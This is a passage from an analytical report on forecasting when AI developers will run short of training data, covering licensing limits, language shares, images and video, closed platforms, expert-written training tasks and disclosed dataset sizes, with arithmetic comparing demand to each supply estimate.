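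| Only sites whose robots.txt blocks no AI crawler entirely | 93 to 95 | 0.1 years earlier |
| Only sites whose terms don't restrict use | 45 to 55 | 0.7 to 0.9 years earlier |
| Only the Common Pile | 1.9 | 4.5 years earlier |

Only the restriction to open licences changes the forecast by more than a year. A ruling that made every objection binding would bring the forecast date forward by only months, because datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. The last row is the least certain, because the Common Pile doesn't include all open text and is filtered less strictly than the 100 trillion tokens.

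A forecaster who counts only some kinds of text as supply must count only the demand from developers who limit themselves to that text. The size of Llama 3's training set can't be used to predict when developers who use only open text will run short, because Meta does not limit itself to such text. The Comma models are a better guide. Their developers were already repeating some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens, so for them the shortage had arrived by 2025.

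Courts could also let developers keep using most text as long as they pay for it. Price would then limit how much they use. The 100 trillion tokens of good web text would cost $10 billion at the rate Huggins reported for books, $10 per 100,000 tokens, and $3 trillion at the rate of the *Bartz* settlement.

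## Other languages, images, video, private data and training tasks

The 100 trillion tokens of good web text include every language, so text in one language can run short while the total looks ample. The total excludes images, video and private messages, which may hold more data than the web's text. It also excludes the practice tasks developers use to train models to reason.

### English, Chinese and the size of the web

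The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet, or OBDILCI (2025), estimates that about 20% of web content is in English and 19% is in Chinese. Common Crawl's figure for English is 45%. Villalobos and colleagues sized the web by counting English words, so using the lower share leaves the estimate of good English text at about 45 trillion tokens and raises the estimate for other languages. A developer who used only English would reach full utilisation 0.9 years before one who used every language if the English share is 45%, and 1.8 years before if it is 20%.

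The choice of source matters much more for Chinese. The last column of the table keeps English at 45 trillion tokens and scales Chinese by the ratio of the two shares.

| Source | What it measures | English | Chinese | Good Chinese text, trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3Techs | Websites | 49.6% | 1.3% | 1.2 |
| Dataprovider | Websites | 51% | About 10% | 9 |
| OBDILCI | Web content, from a model | 20% | 19% | 43 |

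The highest estimate of Chinese text is 36 times the lowest, and datasets would take 4.1 years to grow by that factor. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. A developer who wanted a tenth of a dataset that size to be Chinese would need 3.6 trillion Chinese tokens, which is three times the lowest estimate but a twelfth of the highest.

The 1.3% comes from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), where the Chinese share rose from 1.1% to 1.3% in the year to April 2026. According to W3Techs' *Technologies Overview*, the company counts websites instead of pages, so a site with ten pages counts as much as one with ten million. It also treats all of a domain's subdomains as one site, so all the blogs on wordpress.com count as one. This method would understate any language whose speakers write mostly on a few huge platforms. But *What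 languages does the web speak?*, a post from the web-data company Dataprovider, also counts websites and finds about eight times as much Chinese, so counting websites instead of pages can't explain the whole gap.

OBDILCI argues that lists of the most visited websites have a Western bias. Chinese makes up less than 3% of the content in one such list, although 17.6% of internet users speak Chinese and 15.5% speak English. This criticism applies only partly to the 1.3% figure from W3Techs, which uses that kind of list for its rankings but chooses sites for its main survey in other ways. OBDILCI's own figures come from a model with a stated margin of 20% either way, not from a count of pages. Developers can train only on text they can collect, so the Chinese text within reach is probably well below 43 trillion tokens.

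Multilingual websites complicate any count of the languages on the web. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average. That makes an average of 1.6 language versions per site across all websites, so a survey that recorded one language for each site would miss over a third of the versions. Common Crawl publishes statistics on only the main language of each page. It has acknowledged that its data contains too much English, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

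Smaller languages have far less text. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each account for under 0.1% of the pages in an August 2026 crawl. A language with 0.1% of the 100 trillion tokens would have 100 billion, enough to train a compute-optimal model with 5 billion parameters in one pass.

### The Chinese shortage and the 2028 plan

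*China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that China was running out of good Chinese training text, citing the 1.3% figure. Its other evidence doesn't depend on that figure. The messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin don't share their data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training, so most developers can't get a large part of what people write in Chinese.

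On 8 June 2026, China's National Data Administration published a draft plan to build tested datasets for particular industries by 2028. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) lists fields including scientific research, manufacturing, farming, energy, finance, health care and self-driving cars. The plan covers text, code, images, audio and video. *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, describes China's data as plentiful but split between companies and government agencies, and reports that China intends to share some of the datasets abroad.

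The plan has produced a huge amount of data, but it is hard to compare with a stock of text. *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets*, a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, puts the datasets' total size at over 1,565 petabytes at the end of June, up more than 60% in three months. If this were all plain text, at four bytes per token, it would be about 390,000 trillion tokens, more than 750 times the raw text of the indexed web. Nearly all of it must therefore be something else, such as video or machine measurements. Such data could help a developer build a factory robot but would not ease the shortage of Chinese text.

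Chen (2026) is more hopeful in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*. Chen reports that while US restrictions limit China's access to technology, building up Chinese-language data looks like a "more winnable" contest. Both accounts could be right, because a government can open up text that crawlers can't reach.

Chinese developers have also trained on the answers of American models, a form of distillation, and this supply is shrinking. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say*, in The Standard, reported in November 2026 that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the next large model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total about 0.2 trillion tokens.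 If losing access to so little text can help delay a large model, token counts are a poor guide to how useful text is for training.

### Images and video as token equivalents

An image has no words to count, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many tokens of text would hold as much information. One earlier study had put this at three tokens or more per image. Programs that prepare images for a model often turn each one into several hundred tokens, but many of those are probably redundant. The team took the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product:

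√(3 × 300) = 30 tokens per image

A trillion photos a year for ten years, at 30 tokens each, gives the published total of 300 trillion tokens. The accompanying text mentions a couple of trillion photos a year, which would roughly double the total. The count also includes photos that never leave people's phones, although the paper lists the result as data on the web.

For video, Villalobos and colleagues treated each second as an image. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 0.95 trillion seconds a year. The team assumed ten years of uploads at this rate and took YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic as its share of all video. This gives 135 trillion seconds, or 4,050 trillion tokens at 30 tokens a second. The published total of 1,350 trillion matches ten tokens a second, and the team doesn't explain the difference in the paper.

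The next table shows both recalculated totals. Its last column adds images and video to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text, on the assumption that developers would keep the same share of each after filtering.

| Tokens per image or second of video | Images, trillions | Video, trillions | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 405 | 0.7 years later |
| 30 | 300 | 4,050 | 2.6 years later |
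| 300 | 3,000 | 40,500 | 5.1 years later |
| As published | 300 | 1,350 | 1.6 years later |

Changing the conversion rate alone moves the date by 4.4 years, more than most of a forecaster's choices about text do. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not change their results significantly, which is reasonable for the first row of the table but doubtful for the third.

For language models, the first row may be the closest estimate for video. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, or two to three tokens a second. If most of what a model can learn about language from a video is in the speech, three tokens a second is close to the maximum, and the average would be lower because many videos have long stretches without speech.

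A token equivalent compares amounts of information, which doesn't show whether images make a model better at language. To measure that, a researcher could train one model on text and another on the same text plus images, then find how much extra text the first model needs to match the second on written language. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found some benefit from training on an even mix of text and another kind of data. Setting a conversion rate would require knowing the size of that benefit, so none of the totals in the table counts fresh-equivalent tokens.

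Developers could also record far more video than exists now. If each of the about 7 billion camera sensors made in 2020 filmed for a year, they would produce over 1,000 times the current stock of video. Astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes of data a year, which Villalobos and colleagues equate to roughly a million trillion tokens. Most of this data is repetitive or noisy, and no one knows whether a language model would learn anything from it.

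### Closed platforms, messages and email

Search engines can't index most of what people write on social media. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on four platforms, then divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic to get a total for all social media sites.

| Platform | Text, trillions of tokens | Share of traffic | Implied total, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 3.6% | 3,000 |
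| Instagram | 8 | 1.5% | 580 |
| Twitter | 17 | 1.3% | 1,370 |
| Reddit | 0.6 | 0.44% | 140 |

The Facebook figure assumes 3 billion users, each of whom writes one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens a month. That comes to about 7 trillion tokens a year, which the team rounded up to 10 trillion and multiplied by ten years.

The four totals would agree if text were proportional to traffic, but the highest is 21 times the lowest. Their geometric mean is 760 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expect the totals to be right only to within an order of magnitude, and the error may be larger for Reddit, which they included as a check because it is public. Their stated numbers of posts and comments come to about 5 billion tokens a year, while their calculation uses 75 billion. Using the smaller number would roughly halve the mean.

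The paper's estimate for private messages starts from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020. In a sample of 6 million WhatsApp messages, the average length was 5.66 words. The paper converts this to 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7. Correcting this raises the estimate from 165 trillion tokens a year to about 260 trillion. The paper puts the total stock of messages at over 1,000 trillion tokens.

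Email is the least certain of these sources. People receive over 300 billion emails a day, most of them probably advertisements and newsletters sent to many addresses. If 10% are unique and average 50 words, one year of unique emails contains about 625 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues compare this one-year figure with a stock that built up over a decade, though ten years of email at the same rate would contain ten times as much.

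Excluding email, they put the indexed web (a high estimate), closed platforms and messages at about 1,000 trillion tokens each. A separate calculation based on the number of internet users gives 3,100 trillion tokens for public and closed sites combined. By the rule used throughout this report, tripling the stock delays the date by 1.3 years, close to their own estimate of a year and a half.

They doubt that developers will ever use most of this text. People wrote it without expecting a company to train on it, so training would seriously violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. A model could also reveal private details to other users. Posts on social media are probably worse training material than web pages, and nobody has properly documented the quality of messages.

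Another obstacle is that no single company holds all the text. Meta comes closest, since it owns Facebook, Instagram and the messaging apps. Excluding private messages, Facebook and Instagram hold about 108 trillion tokens by these estimates. If 20% passed a quality filter, as in the middle case for web text, Meta would gain 22 trillion tokens and reach full utilisation less than three months later than a rival without them.

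Chatbot companies have another private source in their users' conversations. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is nearly half the stock of good web text, but it is synthetic data. Only the users' messages are human writing. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that models could learn about the real world from these messages, for example when a user complains that an answer didn't work.

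For now, AI companies mostly can't train on conversations with business customers. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, says that companies win these customers by promising never to train on their data.

### Training tasks and paid experts

The amount of available text is a poor measure of the data supply for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own attempts at each task. The developer needs tasks that are hard enough to teach the model something and a reliable way to score the attempts.

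Suppose a developer has 100,000 tasks, each described in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 100 million tokens. If the model makes 1,000 attempts at each task and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces a trillion tokens. Adding that trillion to the demand for human text would overstate the demand, but a forecaster who counted only the descriptions would miss most of the training.

How much a model learns from each task also depends on how the developer scores the model's work. Forethought notes that a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets a single score. Scoring steps along the way would give the model much more to learn from without any new tasks.

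Developers pay a lot for this kind of data. In "Project Mercury", OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. Forethought cites reported revenues of about $2 billion a year for Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, and around $1 billion for its competitor Surge AI. The company Mechanize turns existing software into tasks in which a model has to rebuild it.

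If the two suppliers spent all $3 billion of their revenues on experts at $150 an hour, they would buy 20 million hours. Experts typing 40 words a minute for all of that time would produce about 0.06 trillion tokens, too little to affect any forecast of the text stock. Each trillion tokens would cost $50 billion, about 500 times the cost of buying and scanning used books. Forethought warns that the revenues overstate how much expert work goes into the best models, because they include the suppliers' margins, less skilled work and work for other customers.

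Paying people to write ordinary text makes much less sense. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Expert examples are worth their price only because they demonstrate skills that are missing from the web.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought divides data shortages into three kinds:

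- A shortage of quantity means that a developer needs more data like the data it has, such as more encyclopedia articles.
- A shortage of quality means that the data covers the right skills but shows them at too low a level. A developer might need expert solutions to replace a student's.
- A shortage of coverage means that a skill is missing from the data. The web has many finished spreadsheets, for example, but few records of how an analyst built one.

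Estimates of the data stock in tokens measure quantity, and quality filters roughly measure quality. Neither measures coverage, meaning whether any skills are missing from the data. China's plan for industrial datasets is mainly meant to improve coverage.

Forethought uses these categories to ask whether a lack of data would prevent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster with roughly constant computing power. Forethought concludes that a lack of data would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if the time needed more than doubled.

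The quantity of data matters least in this argument, because better software means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can run many experiments on the same dataset. Forethought grants that limited high-quality text was a reason for progress to slow in 2025, but says new methods such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

Improving data quality gets harder once AI systems outperform the best people. Until then, developers can filter good human work from bad or pay experts for examples. After that, AI systems have to create better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought expects this to be possible because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

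When an AI system invents a new technique, there is little training data about it at first. Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because they trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. A few papers describing a new technique would not be enough, because language models train on 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person processes in a lifetime. An AI company would have to generate many varied examples or find a way for models to learn from fewer.

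Forethought illustrates why progress could still accelerate. In its example, going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and going from there to superintelligence would take one. If a shortage of data made each step 50% longer, they would take six months and one and a half, so the second would still be much faster. This depends on the shortage lengthening each step by about the same proportion. If the first step were still 50% longer, the second would have to take six times as long for acceleration to stop. Forethought gives no measurement that rules this out, though it notes that the effect could also be the opposite if past progress has already been slowing as data approached the best human quality.

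A reader of the report raised a more basic objection. Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and in a fast-moving field they have to learn this from few examples. If AI systems can't learn efficiently from small amounts of data, the explosion might never begin. Forethought answers that people could keep doing the parts of the research with the least data while AI systems did the rest. This seems plausible for the early stages, but if people have to make the key decisions, they could limit the pace.

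The forecast also relies on past gains in training efficiency, and Forethought accepts that better data may account for a large fraction of them. If so, some of the trend came from human expertise and may not continue without it. Some software improvements also work better with more computation and more data. Forethought says this could block an explosion but counts it as a shortage of computation, so part of its confidence about data comes from how it classifies obstacles.

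Data could still run short before AI systems match human researchers. Forethought says that limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from training on more text, and that a lack of data on research work might significantly delay the automation of AI research. If skills learned in one set of tasks transfer poorly to others, developers would have to build tasks or record people's screens for most parts of a researcher's job.

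Other jobs would need their own records. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work in an occupation would produce 300 years of experience in about four months. Companies may refuse to provide such records because selling them could help competitors. In Forethought's example, three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the third company can claim $4 because its data is now scarce. At least one company would get $3 or less if all three sold, so it has a reason to hold out.

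Forethought expects exclusive contracts, under which each company's data trains a model that only that company can use, to solve much of this problem. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. AI would learn more slowly under such contracts than if companies pooled their data, and the contracts depend on companies trusting the AI developer to keep its promise.

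## What models have been trained on, and the date each definition gives

Forecasts of demand start from datasets that developers have already used. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024 and trained on 15 trillion tokens, is a convenient starting point. The largest dataset disclosed since then has 45 trillion tokens, a total that includes images, audio and video. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, used it to train Inkling, a model released in July 2026.

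The largest exact figure for text alone is 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba used that many for Qwen3 in April 2025 and, according to Alibaba Cloud, for the much larger Qwen3-Max. Meituan's June 2026 model page, *LongCat-2.0*, gives "more than 35 trillion".

### What developers report

Most of the figures below for models up to February 2026 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table that quotes the developers. Figures for later models come from model pages and technical reports such as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

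| Model | Date | Tokens, trillions | What the figure counts | Synthetic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | Tokens seen | Unclear |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 | Tokens seen | None |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 | Size of the dataset | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | Tokens seen | Unclear |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 | Unclear; not only text | Unclear |
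| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | Tokens seen in three stages | Included, amount unclear |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 25 | Tokens seen | At least 2.1 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 | Tokens seen | Over 8 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | Tokens seen | Unclear |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | Over 35 | Tokens seen | Unclear |
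| Inkling | July 2026 | 45 | Tokens seen; not only text | Included, amount unclear |
| K2-Horizon 32B | November 2026 | 22 | Tokens seen | About 10 trillion |

None of these figures is clearly a count of unique tokens. The Allen Institute for AI is unusual in publishing enough detail to calculate one. It trained OLMo 2 32B on up to 6 trillion tokens over 1.5 epochs, so the dataset held about 4 trillion unique tokens. If other developers repeat their text as much, a forecaster who compares total training tokens, including repeats, with a stock of unique tokens gets a date half a year too early.

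DeepSeek-V4's developers report that their dataset has "more than 32T" tokens and that they trained the model on 33 trillion, so it made about one pass over the dataset. The dataset's size is only an upper limit on the amount of unique text, since a dataset can contain copies.

The 36 trillion tokens given for Qwen3 are a total across three stages of training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage of over 30 trillion tokens, a second stage of about 5 trillion with more science, code and synthetic data, and a final stage of hundreds of billions, mostly from long documents. If the later stages reuse documents from the first, the number of unique tokens is below 36 trillion.

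The planned amount of training data can also differ from the amount used. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes a Korean model whose first training stage was planned at about 8 trillion tokens but stopped after 6.4 trillion. Including later stages, the model was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, compared with about 9.8 trillion planned.

The tokenizer matters about as much. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for another recent model, but the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the tokenizers its developers compared theirs with. About 70% of the text comes from Nvidia's public Nemotron collection, which other developers can also use.

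### How much of it people wrote

Large training sets increasingly include text that models wrote. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, was an early example. Microsoft reports that 40% of the model's 10 trillion training tokens were synthetic and another 15% were rewritten web pages.

Larger models have followed. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee. According to The Decoder, the model's synthetic training data consists of 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text, about 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. K2-Horizon, a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on a similar proportion of synthetic text.

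Without the synthetic part, about 9 trillion tokens remain for Trinity Large and 12 trillion for K2-Horizon. Both totals are smaller than the dataset for Llama 3.1, which Meta says contains no synthetic data from other models. These two developers needed less human text in 2026 than Meta did in 2024, although the rewritten pages were also based on human text, some of which may not be in the remaining tokens.

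This fits Epoch AI's expectation that datasets of human text would grow more slowly. But neither developer is among the largest, and nobody outside Alibaba, Meituan or Thinking Machines Lab can do the same subtraction for the biggest datasets in the table.

### Developers that publish no figure

The leading closed developers don't publish dataset sizes for their main models. Google gives them for its open Gemma models (14 trillion tokens for the largest Gemma 3) but not for Gemini. Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes, which ends in August 2025, has no entry for Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. It lists 4.9 trillion for GPT-4, a number OpenAI never published.

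Companies that release a model's weights don't always disclose its training data either. The tracker lists the token counts of five open-weight models from 2024 as undisclosed, including ones from xAI, Mistral and Cohere. Alibaba had reported the largest exact figure for text, but it released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 without a technical report and did not disclose the training data, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

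Other developers have become vaguer. Nvidia reported 25 trillion tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano but "more than 20 trillion" for a later model of similar size. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in Thinking Machines Lab's documentation of its data. According to the model card, the data came from public sources, third parties and synthetic generation, and processing "may include" deduplication. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 45 trillion tokens contain many copies.

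The computation used in training gives a rough idea of how much data closed developers need. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single compute-optimal run on text using that much computation would need about 41 trillion tokens, close to the size of the largest disclosed datasets. Fivefold overtraining, which is not unusual, would raise this to about 90 trillion, so a closed developer could have used twice as much data as anyone has disclosed.

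Estimates made this way can be badly wrong for a single model. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The higher number was probably calculated from training compute. The model uses about 5 billion parameters per token, and dividing the listed 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP by six times that number gives 160 trillion tokens. An analyst who accepted the 150 trillion figure would conclude that datasets grew tenfold in the 16 months after Llama 3 and had already passed the estimated 100 trillion tokens of good, distinct web text.

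### Words or tokens

Our World in Data republishes Epoch AI's figures, and its pages have given contradictory units for language data. In August 2026, the subtitle of *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* gave the unit as words, while the description below it gave individual tokens. The December 2025 version, *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, had the same contradiction. By late November 2026, the chart had become part of *Notable AI models*, a page that combines computation, parameters and data.

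Epoch AI's introduction describes datasets of "tens of trillions of words", but its table mixes words and tokens. Databricks reported 12 trillion tokens for its model DBRX, and the table lists 9.0 trillion, the equivalent in words at the common rate of 0.75 words per token. But for Llama 3 the table lists 15 trillion, the number of tokens Meta reported.

A growth rate calculated from these two entries would be too high because one is in words and the other is in tokens, and converting words to tokens adds 0.12 orders of magnitude. This hardly matters over fifteen years of data, but over two years it adds 0.06 orders of magnitude a year to the growth rate.

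BOND's investor report *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the growth of datasets as 260% a year in words on one page and 250% a year in tokens on another, both from Epoch AI's data. According to the second page, dataset sizes are often measured in total tokens processed, whereas Our World in Data counts each data point once. Readers could reasonably take the same numbers as unique words or as tokens seen. For a model trained for four epochs, those two counts differ by a factor of five.

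### Did datasets keep growing 2.4 times a year?

The next table compares the largest disclosed datasets with a projection that starts at the size of Llama 3's dataset and grows at the 2024 forecast's rate. Sizes are in trillions of tokens.

| Date | Trend from Llama 3 | Largest disclosed, any media | Largest disclosed, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| April 2025 | 36 | 40 | 36 |
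| July 2026 | 107 | 45 | About 36 |
| December 2026 | 151 | 45 | About 36 |

The forecast was almost exactly right for a year, but since April 2025 the largest disclosed text dataset has barely grown, and the largest of any kind has grown by an eighth. From Llama 3 to Inkling, the largest disclosed dataset of any kind grew by an average of 0.21 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.6. The largest text dataset grew by an average of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.4, up to December 2026.

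The first year's growth depends on the token count used for Llama 4. Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for the Scout version and about 22 trillion for Maverick, while Epoch AI lists every Llama 4 model at 30 trillion. With the 30 trillion figure, Qwen3's 36 trillion would still be exactly on the trend.

Older estimates of the trend vary widely. *Trends in training dataset sizes*, an early analysis of more than 200 models, found that language datasets grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6 times. At Epoch AI's faster rate of 3.7 times a year, the largest dataset would now hold about 480 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as any disclosed dataset. A trend fitted to data since 2010 can miss a slowdown in the last two years.

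Individual developers' datasets have also grown more slowly than the forecast. DeepSeek's grew from 14.8 to 33 trillion tokens in about a year and a half, a factor of 1.7 a year. Zhipu AI's grew from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5 in under seven months, a factor of about 1.5 a year.

A shortage of text is only one possible reason for the slow growth. The record is also biased towards slow growth because the companies with the most computation don't publish their dataset sizes. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, compute-optimal datasets would grow by a factor of 2.2 a year. Unless the closed developers put the extra computation into larger models or reinforcement learning, their datasets have probably grown faster than the disclosed ones.

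Overtraining also weakens the link between dataset size and training computation. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Qwen3 model used an eighth of the computation of Llama 3.1 405B but more than twice the data. Alibaba also trained a version with 0.6 billion parameters on all 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. A developer can therefore set a record for dataset size with modest computation, and later models can use far more computation without breaking that record.

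Villalobos and colleagues' 100-fold overtraining scenario, which projected full use of the data stock in 2025, did not happen, at least among developers that publish their dataset sizes. Their main projection, 400 trillion tokens in 2028, is still possible, but growth would have to accelerate sharply. Datasets would have to triple every year from Inkling's 45 trillion tokens to get there by mid-2028.

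### Was the 2022 prediction right?

The 2022 forecast had high-quality text running out in early or mid-2024. Whether it came true depends on the test.

The forecast's timing was excellent if the test is whether a dataset became larger than the estimated stock. Even before Llama 3, DBRX, announced in March 2024, was trained on 12 trillion tokens, or about 9.6 trillion words, which is just over the estimate. This confirms the forecast of dataset growth but not the estimate of supply.

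Developers could still find text of the same standard, mostly by filtering the web more carefully, and that is a better test of the supply. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes Llama 3's mix as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. These categories differ from those in the 2022 forecast, so we can't tell from them how much of the mix the forecasters would have called high-quality. But within a year of Llama 3, Alibaba had trained on more than three times the estimated stock.

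The strictest test is whether data had become a binding constraint. No developer has published training runs that would show this for a leading model in 2024. Growing use of synthetic data isn't enough evidence, because developers may prefer it even when they have plenty of human text.

### Claims that data has already run out

In January 2025 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, said that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" "basically last year" (2024). TRT World reports that he saw synthetic data as the only way to add more training data, through a process in which a model writes an essay or a thesis and then grades itself. He acknowledged that the model may fail to detect when it has made up an answer.

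Taken literally, Musk's claim is far from true. The largest dataset disclosed in 2024 held 18 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the estimated good text on the indexed web, and it left out most printed books and private messages. A narrower claim, that a developer had used nearly all the good English text in Common Crawl by the end of 2024, is more plausible, because FineWeb held only 15 trillion tokens even with many duplicates left in. xAI doesn't publish its dataset sizes, so outsiders can't check whether Musk was describing his own company's experience.

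Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a different claim at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He argued that pre-training as people knew it would end because computing power keeps growing while data does not, as there is only one internet. He called this "peak data", by analogy with oil. This is mainly a claim about growth rates, and forecasters largely agree with it, since they expect the stock to grow by at most 10% a year. It doesn't mean that developers had used all the available data. The largest disclosed text dataset doubled within five months of the talk and then stopped growing. The halt fits Sutskever's view better than the doubling does, but it could also have happened because the leading companies decided to stop publishing the sizes of their datasets.

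Later accounts tend to merge these claims with the forecasts. Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, also quoted by TRT World, linked Musk's remark to a paper suggesting that public data could run out by 2026. But Musk was describing something he thought had already happened, while the paper projected a future date.

*AI Summer, Data Winter* (Verhulst, 2026) quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index on "peak data" and on projections that data will be exhausted between 2026 and 2032. That range matches the 80% interval Epoch AI published in 2024. Repeating it two years later adds no evidence, and disclosed datasets have grown more slowly since then, which is a reason to move the range later. Verhulst also treats exhaustion as a possible "structural ceiling" on AI, whereas Epoch AI forecast only when the data would be fully used.

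### The same demand against each supply

The dates below come from simple arithmetic, and none of them is a published forecast. Demand starts at 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and grows by g orders of magnitude a year. The stock stays fixed at S trillion tokens:

date = April 2024 + log10(S / 15) / g years

The first rate, 0.38, comes from the 2024 forecast. The second, 0.20, is the early historical estimate and is close to the growth from Llama 3 to Inkling. The third, 0.14, is the recent rate for disclosed text datasets. Dates are in decimal years, so 2026.5 means the middle of 2026.

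| What counts as supply | Trillions of tokens | g = 0.38 | g = 0.20 | g = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text in the Common Pile | 1.9 | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| High-quality text, 2022 estimate | 11 | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Filtered web text whose sites' terms don't restrict use | 50 | 2025.7 | 2026.9 | 2028.0 |
| All filtered, distinct web text | 100 | 2026.5 | 2028.4 | 2030.2 |
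| The same, with repeats adding a fifth | 120 | 2026.7 | 2028.8 | 2030.7 |
| The same, with Epoch AI's allowance for repeats | 400 | 2028.0 | 2031.4 | 2034.5 |
| Unfiltered text on public and closed sites | 3,100 | 2030.4 | 2035.9 | 2040.8 |

"Passed" means the stock was already smaller than Llama 3's dataset. For openly licensed text, this isn't a meaningful forecast, because Meta didn't restrict itself to such text. The 400 trillion in the sixth row is Epoch AI's projection for 2028, which already includes some growth in the stock.

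Extrapolating small experiments to a trillion parameters suggests changing the allowance for repeats from Epoch AI's figure to a fifth. This change brings the date forward by 1.4 years at the fastest rate and 3.7 years at the slowest.

The last row overstates how much text closed platforms could add, because it has no quality filter. If developers kept 20% of that text, 620 trillion tokens would remain, and the date at the fastest rate would be 2028.5 instead of 2030.4.

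At the 2024 rate, a training dataset should have matched all the filtered, distinct web text by the middle of 2026, but the largest disclosed dataset holds less than half as much. The two columns with slower growth fit the public record better, but their dates would be too late if a closed developer is well ahead. If such a developer trained on 100 trillion tokens in December 2026, growth since Llama 3 would have averaged 0.31 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a dataset would reach 400 trillion tokens in late 2028, not far from Epoch AI's forecast.

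Two corrections to demand would move the dates later. If half the tokens in the largest datasets were synthetic, as in Trinity Large and K2-Horizon, and models wrote them from documents already in the datasets, demand for human text would halve, delaying every future date by 0.8 years at the fastest growth rate and 2.2 years at the slowest. If developers typically make 1.5 passes over their text, as with OLMo 2, the dates for 50 and 100 trillion distinct tokens would be 0.5 to 1.3 years later. The rows that include an allowance for repeats don't need this second correction, because they already compare tokens seen with a stock enlarged by repetition.

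When demand grows more slowly, any disagreement about the size of the stock changes the date by more. Raising the stock from 100 trillion to 3,100 trillion tokens delays the date by 3.9 years at the fastest growth rate and 10.7 years at the slowest. Assuming a fixed stock also causes a larger error. If filtered web text grew by 10% a year from its 2024 level, its date would be about three months later at the fastest rate, but almost two and a half years later at the slowest.

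## What a data forecast should report

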